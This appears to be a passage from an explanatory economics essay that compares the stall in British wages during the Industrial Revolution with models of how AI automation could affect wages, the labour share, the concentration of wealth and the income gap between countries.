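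The argument holds only if machines and workers are poor substitutes. Allen puts the elasticity of substitution between them at about 0.2 in 1810, partly because every new job in a town needed housing and streets as well as tools.

Higher profits eventually ended the shortage. Household budgets from the period show that workers on average saved nothing, so owners of land and capital did all the saving. Allen estimates that

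investment as a share of output = 0.138 × land's share of income + 0.196 × capital's share of income

With Allen's income shares, this gives 7.5 percent in the 1780s and 9.3 percent in the 1840s. The capital stock therefore grew faster, and once it had caught up with technology, wages rose along with output.

In Allen's data, the yearly return on capital rises from about 10 percent in the late 18th century to over 20 percent in the middle of the 19th, as the theory requires. But Allen calculates profits as what remains of output after wages and rents, so any error in wages or prices becomes an error in profits. In Crafts's estimates, the return rises only from 10 to 17 percent between 1770 and 1860, and most of that rise comes before 1800, too early to explain flat wages after 1800. Allen also fitted the model to a large fall in labour's share of income between 1770 and 1860, which may never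 have happened.

### Machines in place of skilled workers

Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on what the machines did. A machine that takes over a task raises average output per worker, but employers pay according to what one more worker would add, and that can fall. Wages rise if automation creates enough work in tasks that machines cannot do or in new tasks. Even then, workers who cannot bargain may get little of the gain.

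In the cotton industry, automation at first helped the weavers who used handlooms at home, but it ruined them after factories began to install power looms. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 18th century and about 300 hours with powered machines around 1795. The cheap yarn created so much work for weavers that many former spinners took up weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a weaver could reportedly earn 40 shillings (480 pence) for a four-day week.

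| Year | Handloom weavers | Their weekly earnings (pence) | Cotton factory workers, including spinners | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 | 90,000 | few |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 | 126,000 | 14,150 |
| 1830–31 | 240,000 | 75 | 187,000 | – |
| 1833 | 213,000 | – | 208,000 | at least 100,000 |
| 1850 | 40,000 | – | 331,000 | – |
| 1862 | 3,000 | – | 452,000 | – |

In 1835 a parliamentary committee calculated that a weaver's weekly pay bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Weavers' earnings fell for about 25 years, and the occupation took another 30 to disappear. A man who learned to weave at 15 in 1805 would have spent his whole working life in a declining trade.

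Few weavers could move to factory work. Factories had only 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, whom they could pay less and control more easily. Many weavers also hated the idea of factory discipline. The law banned unions, fewer than one man in ten could vote, and factory owners in the same district agreed not to hire each other's former workers. In 1819 cavalry charged a crowd of about 60,000 people demanding political reform in Manchester and killed up to 18 of them, according to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* That year David Ricardo, a leading economist and member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce demand for labour, a view he withdrew in a new chapter published in 1821.

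The power loom probably explains only part of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work*, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's summary of Acemoglu and Johnson's research, attributes the fall to the loom's spread between 1800 and 1820. But early power looms were hardly faster than handlooms. If each of the 14,150 power looms in use in 1820 did the work of three weavers, together they replaced about 42,000 weavers, less than a fifth of the number still working. Weavers had already lost more than half their pay by 1820. Their numbers had more than doubled since 1788, so much of the early fall must have come from too many people entering the trade. By the mid-1820s a power loom was more than seven times as fast as a handloom, which ended any hope that pay would recover.

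Cotton was also too small to hold down the average British wage by itself. Handloom weavers made up about 4 percent of the workforce, so halving their pay would have lowered the average by only about 2 percent. Threshing machines also took away the winter earnings of farm labourers, who rioted and broke the machines between 1830 and 1832. But textiles, metals and machine-making together employed only 13 percent of workers as late as 1851. Replacement by machines is therefore a much better explanation of who lost most than of why average wages stalled. Weak bargaining power could have held wages down in every industry, but employers' gains should then have reduced labour's share of income, and Crafts finds little sign of that after 1800.

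### More people

Bouscasse and colleagues explain the pause in wage growth by population growth, without any shift of income from workers to employers. In their model, population growth lowers wages because land is fixed, and England's population boom after 1740 offset much of the wage gains that rising productivity would have produced.

Crafts and Mills (2022) estimate in *Considering the Counterfactual* that real wages would fall if the population grew by more than 0.4 percent a year before 1760, or 1.5 percent afterwards. Britain's population grew by 1.34 percent a year in the first half of the 19th century, which left little room for wages to rise. Crafts calculates that in the older economy the extra people born by 1820 would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead, wages rose by 12 percent between 1770 and 1820. Workers therefore did better than they would have in the older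 economy, though few would have noticed.

Allen points out that the population grew about as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly. Bouscasse and colleagues can answer that land's weight in production had by then fallen by almost half, so each additional person lowered wages less. This is convincing if their estimate of land's declining role is right. But their model assumes competitive labour markets, so it could not detect weak bargaining power even if that mattered a great deal.

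Population growth is the best supported of the three explanations for the average wage, because it is compatible with a stable labour share. Allen's model also supports it. When Allen removes population growth from the simulation, wages keep up with output almost throughout.

### A transition without a population boom

Populations in rich countries now grow slowly or shrink, so the explanations for the pause in British wage growth lead to different expectations about a second industrial revolution. If Bouscasse and colleagues are right that population growth held wages down, wages should rise with productivity from the start this time, unless machines act like a huge increase in the number of workers.

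Allen's model also predicts no pause under those conditions, but only if technology improves at a moderate pace. Between 1800 and 1830, technology made workers about 1.3 percent more effective each year, and the workforce also grew by about 1.3 percent a year. With a constant workforce, technology that made workers 2.6 percent more effective each year would create the same shortage of capital. Labour's share of income would then fall, although each worker's wage could still rise.

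On Acemoglu and Johnson's account, wages could stagnate again whatever the size of the population if firms used new machines mainly to replace people, few new tasks appeared, and workers had little power to demand a share of the gains. The weavers' history suggests that workers in one occupation can suffer for decades, whichever explanation of average wages is correct.

### Health and working hours

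Wages leave out much of what changed in workers' lives. Figures in a Bank of England presentation put life expectancy at birth in England and Wales at 41.1 years in 1811–20 and 41.2 years in 1861–70. It rose from 43.3 to 46.5 years in the countryside, but only from 32.5 to 33.0 in large towns. The national average hardly changed because so many people moved to towns, where life expectancy was lower. In parts of Manchester, 33 toilets served more than 7,000 people. Army records suggest that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s, which points to worse food or more disease in childhood. However, army volunteers may not have been typical.

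People also seem to have worked more. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that the number of days worked per year had risen well above its medieval level by the early 19th century, though other historians find a smaller change. By the 1830s, handloom weavers were working 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of their old pay. If working time rose in general, some of the growth in output per worker came from longer hours rather than better technology, and part of the 35 percent rise in yearly incomes paid for the extra work.

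### What ended the pause

Real wages began to grow steadily in the 1830s or 1840s, depending on the series, so whatever ended the pause must have started by then. Faster productivity growth and investment fit this timing best. In Crafts's figures, output per worker grew 0.31 percent a year between 1800 and 1830 and 0.92 percent a year between 1830 and 1860. Annual growth of the capital stock rose from 1.7 to 2.9 percent while the workforce kept growing at 1.3 percent, so capital per worker grew about four times as fast as before. This supports Allen's account of the recovery, even if the earlier rise in profits was smaller than Allen thought.

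New kinds of work also helped, though their timing is less clear. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that railways and heavy industry created new jobs in design, repair and office work, which became common only after about 1850. But lower-middle-class families, such as clerks' and shopkeepers', had already grown from 8.6 percent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. New occupations were spreading throughout the pause, so a lack of them is unlikely to have been its main cause. Cotton factory workers, who had few such openings, got little increase in real pay until about 1850.

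Schooling expanded too late, since the children born in the 1850s, who got more than twice as many years of it as those born at the start of the century, did not start work until the 1860s. Allen also notes that pay gaps between occupations stayed constant during the Industrial Revolution, which suggests that employers were not competing harder for educated workers.

Voting rights and secure legal status for unions also came too late to start the rise in wages. The Reform Act of 1832 gave Manchester its own members of Parliament, but most urban working men could not vote until 1867, and unions gained secure legal status only in the 1870s. Political change may have helped workers earlier in other ways. In 1833 Parliament passed a Factory Act that restricted child labour and appointed inspectors to enforce it, and in 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive by taxing imported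 grain.

Unions and voters may have had more influence on wages later in the century. Between 1860 and 1900 real wages grew by 1.61 percent a year and output per worker by only 1.03 percent, so workers regained some of the share of output that they had lost earlier in Allen's figures. Cheap American grain and emigration also raised real wages then. Allen's model reproduces most of the rise without grain, emigration, unions or votes, which suggests that capital and productivity explain most of it.

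### The Great Divergence

The gaps between countries grew more than the gap between British workers and their employers. Historians call this widening between countries the Great Divergence, and the Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI could cause another. The table gives the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates of income per person, in 1990 dollars rounded to the nearest 50. The 1820 figures are rough, especially for Asia.

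| Country | 1820 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1,700 | 4,500 |
| United States | 1,250 | 4,100 |
| Germany | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| Japan | 650 | 1,200 |
| China | 600 | 550 |
| India | 550 | 600 |

British income per person was about three times India's in 1820 and seven and a half times in 1900. The gap widened this much with growth of only 1.2 percent a year in Britain and 0.1 percent in India. The countries that fell behind were those that hardly industrialised at all. The United States and Germany industrialised later than Britain, but by 1900 the United States had almost caught up and Germany was not far behind.

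Historians disagree about when the gap opened, and the date affects which causes are plausible. Kenneth Pomeranz, who popularised the term in *The Great Divergence* (2000), argued that the richest parts of China were about as well off as England until the late 18th century. He argued that Britain then pulled ahead because it had coal close to its industries and could draw on land in the Americas. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson date the start to around 1500, when Atlantic trade began to enrich western Europe and, they argue, strengthened merchants who wanted secure property rights. Allen's wage data favour an early start, because by the 18th century British and Dutch workers already earned more than workers elsewhere in Europe or Asia.

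Allen's argument that expensive labour made machines profitable in Britain may also explain why machines spread so unevenly. In the 1760s English and Indian weavers used similar looms, but by the late 19th century Britain and America used power looms while poorer countries still wove by hand. Suppose a power loom costs 10 shillings a week and replaces two weavers. The loom saves its owner 6 shillings a week if weavers earn 8 shillings each, but loses 6 if they earn 2. Poor countries therefore have little reason to mechanise, and without machines their wages stay low. But Japan industrialised with cheap labour, so low wages cannot have made industrialisation impossible.

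Empire and slavery also affected who gained. Britain restricted imports of Indian cotton cloth in the early 18th century, before its own industry could compete. India, later a British colony, could not protect its weavers in the same way. British mills increasingly bought their raw cotton from the United States, where the crop grew from 2 million pounds in 1791 to 182 million in 1821. Enslaved people grew most of it. Their labor made cheap cloth possible, but they received none of the gains, and slaveholders forced many of them to move to new plantations across the Deep South.

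The gap between countries lasted far longer than Engels' pause. British wages caught up with output within a few decades, but according to the Council of Economic Advisers, broad convergence between rich and developing countries has occurred only in the last 25 years.

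## Who would gain if machines could replace most labour

The average wage depends on two numbers that AI could push in opposite directions:

average wage = labour share × output per worker

Suppose workers receive 60 percent of income, and machines then raise output per worker tenfold. If the labour share falls to 10 percent, the average wage rises by two thirds. If it falls to 3 percent, the average wage halves. A collapse in the labour share can therefore raise or lower the average wage, depending on how far the share falls and how much output per worker grows. The average can also hide large differences between occupations. In the Anthropic Institute's faster scenarios, office workers' pay falls while electricians' pay rises.

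### When wages rise and when they fall

In nearly every model of full automation that Trammell and Korinek survey, labour's share of income falls towards zero. The effect on wages is harder to predict because it depends on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

Suppose production needs only people and machines, and doubling both doubles output (constant returns to scale). More machines then cannot lower the average wage. Trammell and Korinek compare humanoid robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as everyone else, wages return to their old level once the economy has built enough equipment for the larger workforce. If their skills differ, both groups gain by specialising, and the total pay of existing workers rises, though people in the jobs the newcomers do best may still lose.

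How fast wages rise depends on how easily machines replace people. If machines improve but people do not, and the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, then in the long run

wage growth = output growth / elasticity of substitution

If output grows by 20 percent a year, wages grow by about 10 percent a year when the elasticity of substitution between machines and labour is 2, and by about 4 percent when it is 5. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages do not grow. Output grows faster than wages in all three cases, so labour's share of income falls towards zero even where wages are rising quickly.

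Natural resources make the outlook for wages worse, because people and machines compete for a fixed supply. If resources earn a fixed share of income, wages rise only if the elasticity of substitution between people and machines is below one divided by that share. With today's share of about 5 percent, the limit is 20, so wages could rise even if machines were very good substitutes. With a share of 30 percent, the limit is 3.3. If machines are perfect substitutes and only machines improve, wages fall towards zero.

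The direction of technical change matters because owners can put their capital into robots or into tools for human workers. Better robots draw capital away from the tools, which makes each worker less productive. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if capital earns 40 percent of the income from production that uses human workers, wages rise only if workers' technology improves more than two-thirds as fast as robots do. If robots improve by 9 percent a year, for example, workers' technology has to improve by more than 6 percent. Inventors would have little reason to achieve this, because machines would by then be more plentiful than workers, which would make improving machines more profitable. Trammell and Korinek therefore doubt that governments could permanently steer technology towards helping workers.

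### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the years before machines can do everything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can perform every task people can. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power they require, and machines take over the simplest first. One machine does the work of one person in any task it can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. As long as people do only the tasks that machines cannot, output is

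1/Y = (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L) / A

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K the number of machines, L the number of workers and A the level of technology. The wage is what one more worker adds to output. The table gives the wages that follow from Korinek and Suh's starting values, with today's wage set at 100.

| Tasks machines can do | Same number of machines | Twice as many | Four times as many |
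|---|---|---|---|
| 61 percent (start) | 100 | 146 | 181 |
| 70 percent | 83 | 156 | 236 |
| 80 percent | 44 | 119 | 255 |
| 90 percent | 36 | 37 | 122 |
| 100 percent | 36 | 36 | 36 |

Adding machines raises wages as long as some tasks need people, but automating more tasks eventually lowers wages. If the share of tasks automated rises from 61 to 80 percent and nobody builds more machines, output grows by 31 percent but wages fall by more than half, because displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks. With four times as many machines, the same automation raises wages by 155 percent. Once machines can do every task, a worker adds only as much output as one more machine would, however many machines there are.

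Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment at several speeds.

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Rise with output, at about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
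| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Output eventually grows by 18 percent a year in both AGI scenarios. That is also the fastest pace at which the model's capital stock can grow in the long run, which limits how fast automation can proceed without wages collapsing. If machines take over less than 9 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, faster automation means faster wage growth. Between 9 and 18 percent, wages still grow, but investment limits how fast. Above 18 percent, they collapse and stay low. Jones and Tonetti estimate a pace of 1.7 percent a year since 1950, far below either limit. The limits depend on how productive machines are. Korinek and Suh assume that under full automation each unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. If it produced 0.3 units, wages would collapse once automation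 exceeded 8 percent a year instead of 18.

The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. Trammell and Korinek point out that past data on output and wages cannot show how productive a person will be compared with a machine that does the same work. Another model could fit the past data equally well and predict a wage after full automation much higher or lower than 36.

Limited natural resources can make wages collapse even when automation is slow. When Korinek and Suh add a resource that earns 10 percent of income to their business-as-usual scenario, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. Technology does not otherwise improve in that simulation, so the resource shortage limits investment sooner than it would in practice. If machines also speed up research, wages and the returns to all other inputs rise.

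### Wages and the price of computing

Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, asks what happens in the long run if AI can do every kind of work and computing power keeps growing. Firms can then replace any worker with enough computing, which limits what they will pay:

wage = output from one unit of computing × units needed to replace the worker

Suppose a unit of computing adds $1 of output an hour and replacing an accountant takes 20 units. No firm would pay the accountant more than $20 an hour, because computing would be cheaper. Competition would keep the wage from falling below that, since hiring the accountant would free 20 units for other work. The accountant would still earn $20 an hour if the economy later had a thousand times as much computing.

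Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from accessory work, which does not. Energy production and logistics are probably bottlenecks, and AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Hospitality and the arts may be accessory, and some of that work could remain entirely human. It would not make people rich, because it stays human only if people are so plentiful that replacing them is not worth the computing power.

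The labour share then depends on how the computing equivalent of all workers compares with the economy's total computing power. Restrepo puts the human brain at between 10^15 and 10^18 calculations a second. The world's AI computers could perform about 10^22 a second in 2025, and Trammell and Korinek report that the stock of Nvidia chips has doubled about every ten months. If that pace continued, computers would match three billion workers after about 7 years on the low brain estimate, or 15 on the high one. If AI could use computing power as effectively as brains do, the labour share would by then be about half. Ten more doublings would cut it to 0.1 percent.

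The path to that point could be smooth or abrupt. If computing is the scarce input, firms automate each kind of work only when they can afford the computing, and total wages never fall. If inventing the AI is the harder part, the computing is already available, and a whole occupation can lose its value as soon as a system can do its work. Meanwhile, people in occupations not yet automated may earn far more than the cost of the computing that will later replace them, and Restrepo describes their high pay as luck.

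Restrepo also proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. The proof uses a thought experiment in which some workers move to a zone without AI, where they could produce what they did before. A competitive economy already employs everyone where they add the most, so these workers must be producing at least as much outside the zone.

The two results are compatible because the earlier economy in Restrepo's proof has no computing power or other capital. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after the collapse equals what people would earn with no machines. Today's workers earn more than that because they have factories, vehicles and power stations to work with. If they moved to a zone without AI, they would have to rent such equipment at the rate it could earn elsewhere. Restrepo's result therefore rules out wages below what people could produce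 unaided, but not a large fall from present levels. Restrepo adds that the argument fails if AI uses up a limited resource that workers also need.

### Physical tasks

Machines may, however, remain unable to do some essential work. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that reasoning is often easier to automate than movements a child makes without thinking. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds this observation to Restrepo's equations. In the resulting model, workers keep a positive share of income if even one essential physical task can never be automated, or if computing power stops growing too early. When the elasticity of substitution between mental and physical work is one, that share equals the weight of physical work in production.

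In Bara's numerical example, mental and physical work have equal weight, and physical work takes ten million times as much computing. AI takes over mental work after about 12 years, and the labour share falls to one half. It stays there until there is enough computing power to automate physical work too, 92 years after the start. Bara assumes that computing power grows by 22 percent a year. If it doubled every ten months instead, AI would take over physical work after about 22 years.

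Very high costs therefore only delay the fall in the labour share. The fall can be prevented only if some tasks are impossible to automate, and Bara assumes that such tasks exist but does not identify them. If they do exist, workers could do better than in Bara's example, because with an elasticity below one, spending would shift towards the scarce human work and the labour share would rise.

New kinds of work offer workers less protection. Trammell and Korinek accept that technology has always created new tasks, but they argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, so machines that matched all of them could also do the new tasks. The exceptions would be tasks that buyers want a person to do, and Korinek and Suh find that enough of these could keep wages growing after full automation becomes possible.

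### Whether wages would recover as they did in Britain

British wages recovered after Engels' pause because firms needed people to run their new equipment, which made labour scarce. Fully automated machines would not have this effect, because they need nobody to run them. In Korinek and Suh's bout-of-automation scenario, investment ends the wage slump only because many tasks still need people. If few such tasks remained, more investment would not bring wages back.

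If machines could replace most labour, British landowners during the Industrial Revolution may be a better precedent for workers than British workers of that period. Landowners' share of income fell by more than half, yet they grew richer because total output grew so much. Workers could also grow richer as their share fell if machines remained imperfect substitutes for them. But landowners could sell their land and buy railway shares, whereas workers can't sell their future labour in advance, so most people would find it hard to acquire capital before wages fell.

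### Who owns the machines

If most income came from capital, the distribution of income would depend on who owned the capital. In 2013 the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate over generations, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, think he was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without more workers to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. They expect this to stop limiting the concentration of wealth once machines can work without people.

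Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is zero if everyone has the same amount and one if a single person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and every dollar of wealth earned the same return, the US figure for income would rise to 0.75, above the highest on record for any country, which is 0.63 in South Africa in 2014.

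Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher, because people own different kinds of wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42 percent own no shares. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. The largest gains may go to young private companies, which most people cannot invest in. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

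Differences in saving would then compound. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes that earn 20 percent a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a quarter of its income, so its fortune grows by 15 percent a year. After 50 years the first family is more than eight times as rich. Today a talented newcomer can overtake an old fortune by founding a company, but if AI did the founding and managing, the profits would go to whoever owned the AI.

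Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that a labour share of zero is an extreme case that requires either machines that are perfect substitutes for people or capital that grows without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if its return always exceeds the return savers demand plus the value machines lose through wear and obsolescence. Rapid progress makes equipment obsolete sooner. If equipment lost 30 percent of its value a year and savers wanted 3 percent, investment would stop being profitable once the return fell below 33 percent. The labour share might settle at 30 percent instead of zero.

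Albrecht is right that the path between today's economy and full automation matters, but the 33 percent hurdle may be too low to stop capital from accumulating. Binder's estimates imply that a fully automated economy would produce goods worth about 67 percent of its capital each year. Limits on natural resources could eventually lower that return, though probably not before capital had grown many times over.

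The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that AI could take over everything while property law stayed the same, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. Trammell and Patel's forecast does need property rights to stay stable for generations, and they accept that wars or heavy taxes would interrupt it. But a world without secure property might not be more equal, since whoever controlled the machines could keep them.

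### Proposals for sharing the gains

Redistribution would be easy arithmetically. In the example where output rises tenfold and the labour share falls to 3 percent, a tax of about 3 percent on all other income would restore workers' old pay, and a tax of 10 percent would raise their income to more than double that level. The table lists the main proposals and what each would need to work.

| Proposal | What it requires |
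|---|---|
| Progressive tax on capital | Agreement between countries, and acceptance of slower growth |
| Tax on large inheritances, with grants to people who inherit little | Control over trusts and foundations that preserve fortunes |
| Tax on consumption, paid out equally to everyone | A government that can promise not to cut it later, or the rich will postpone spending |
| Tax on land and natural resources | A way to separate land's value from that of buildings, and a resource share well above today's 5 percent |
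| Wider ownership of shares | Savings or public grants for people who own nothing, and access to private companies |
| Public ownership of computing power | Computing that stays scarce enough to earn high returns |
| Slower automation | Limits that firms and rival countries cannot evade, and the loss of some output |

Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, applied worldwide. They admit that it would slow growth more than it does today, because growth in an automated economy comes from investment. It would also be easier to avoid. Suppose an investor splits a fortune evenly between two countries, one of them raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. With returns of 5 percent a year, the second country has twice as much of the fortune as the first after about eight years. With returns of 100 percent, that takes less than a year.

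Albrecht objects that a worldwide agreement would solve only half the problem, since people can also escape the tax by saving less. With fewer machines to work with, workers would earn less. Suppose the labour share is 60 percent and savers insist on the same return after tax. A tax that raises the return firms must pay by 10 percent then lowers wages by about 7 percent in the long run. Its revenue roughly equals what workers lose, so they would end up about where they started even if they received all of it. Korinek and Suh's model supports this objection for the transition, when investment keeps wages ahead of automation. Under full automation there would be hardly any wages left to protect, and the case for taxing capital would be much stronger.

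Wider ownership avoids some of these problems if it comes early. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* (2025) compares AI to the self-acting mule, a spinning machine of the 1820s, and recommends spreading capital ownership. Giving everyone shares before the shares rise in value would cost less than taxing fortunes afterwards. It would not stop inequality from growing again, because some people would sell their shares and others would save more. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource, like land. Korinek and Suh expect computing power to earn very high returns only until supply catches up, so a public fund would eventually have to hold other kinds of capital too.

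All of these proposals depend on political support from people whose work the economy no longer needs. According to one theory, democracy spread because industrial workers could organise and stop production. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of that power, but only if countries deliberately find other ways to give ordinary people influence. It would be safer to set up taxes and shared ownership while workers can still stop production.

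### A second divergence between countries

National taxes and shareholdings would do little for people in countries that own few machines. The January 2026 report by the US Council of Economic Advisers on a second Great Divergence compares countries' AI investment, performance and use. It generally ranks the United States first, China second and the European Union third.

| Measure | Evidence of a gap | Qualification |
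|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2024 | United States $109 billion, China $9 billion | Chinese public spending was an estimated $56 billion in 2025 |
| AI computing capacity, May 2025 | United States about 74 percent | The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total |
| Best models | Seven countries have a model in the top 200 | The seventh is only 11 months behind the first |
| Use of generative AI, 2024 | Low-income countries under 1 percent | Middle-income countries 50 percent |

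These figures show who is building AI, which is weak evidence about future incomes. The report does not forecast how far incomes will diverge, and it leaves out AGI, the case in which the models predict the largest effects. Its purpose is also openly political: it describes the Trump administration as "laying the groundwork for American AI dominance" and ends with a long account of the president's policies on investment, deregulation and energy. The council wanted to show the benefits of leading the race, so it had good reason to stress the American lead. But the underlying data come mostly from outside researchers, and the report includes the figures that suggest a smaller gap.

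AI could plausibly help poorer countries catch up faster, at least while people still do most of the work. British power looms took decades to reach poor countries, but anyone with a phone and a connection can use a recent AI model. Many countries skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and the Council suggests that AI could spread similarly. Advice from an AI doctor or engineer is also worth most where human experts are scarce. The obstacles are basic, such as unreliable electricity. The evidence on who benefits is mixed. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in coding, writing and customer service, but widened it among entrepreneurs in developing countries.

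Full automation would weaken the main force that helps poor countries catch up with rich ones. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly because imported machines and methods make their many workers far more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if production no longer required workers, countries' incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital they owned at the start. Natural resources would help a few countries, such as the Gulf states where American firms are building data centres. But resources earn only a small share of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

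Robot factories could still be built in poor countries, since they would not need skilled workers nearby. Output there might grow very fast while local incomes hardly rose, because the profits would go to owners abroad. The host government could tax the factories, but if they could operate almost anywhere, their owners would choose a country that taxed them less.
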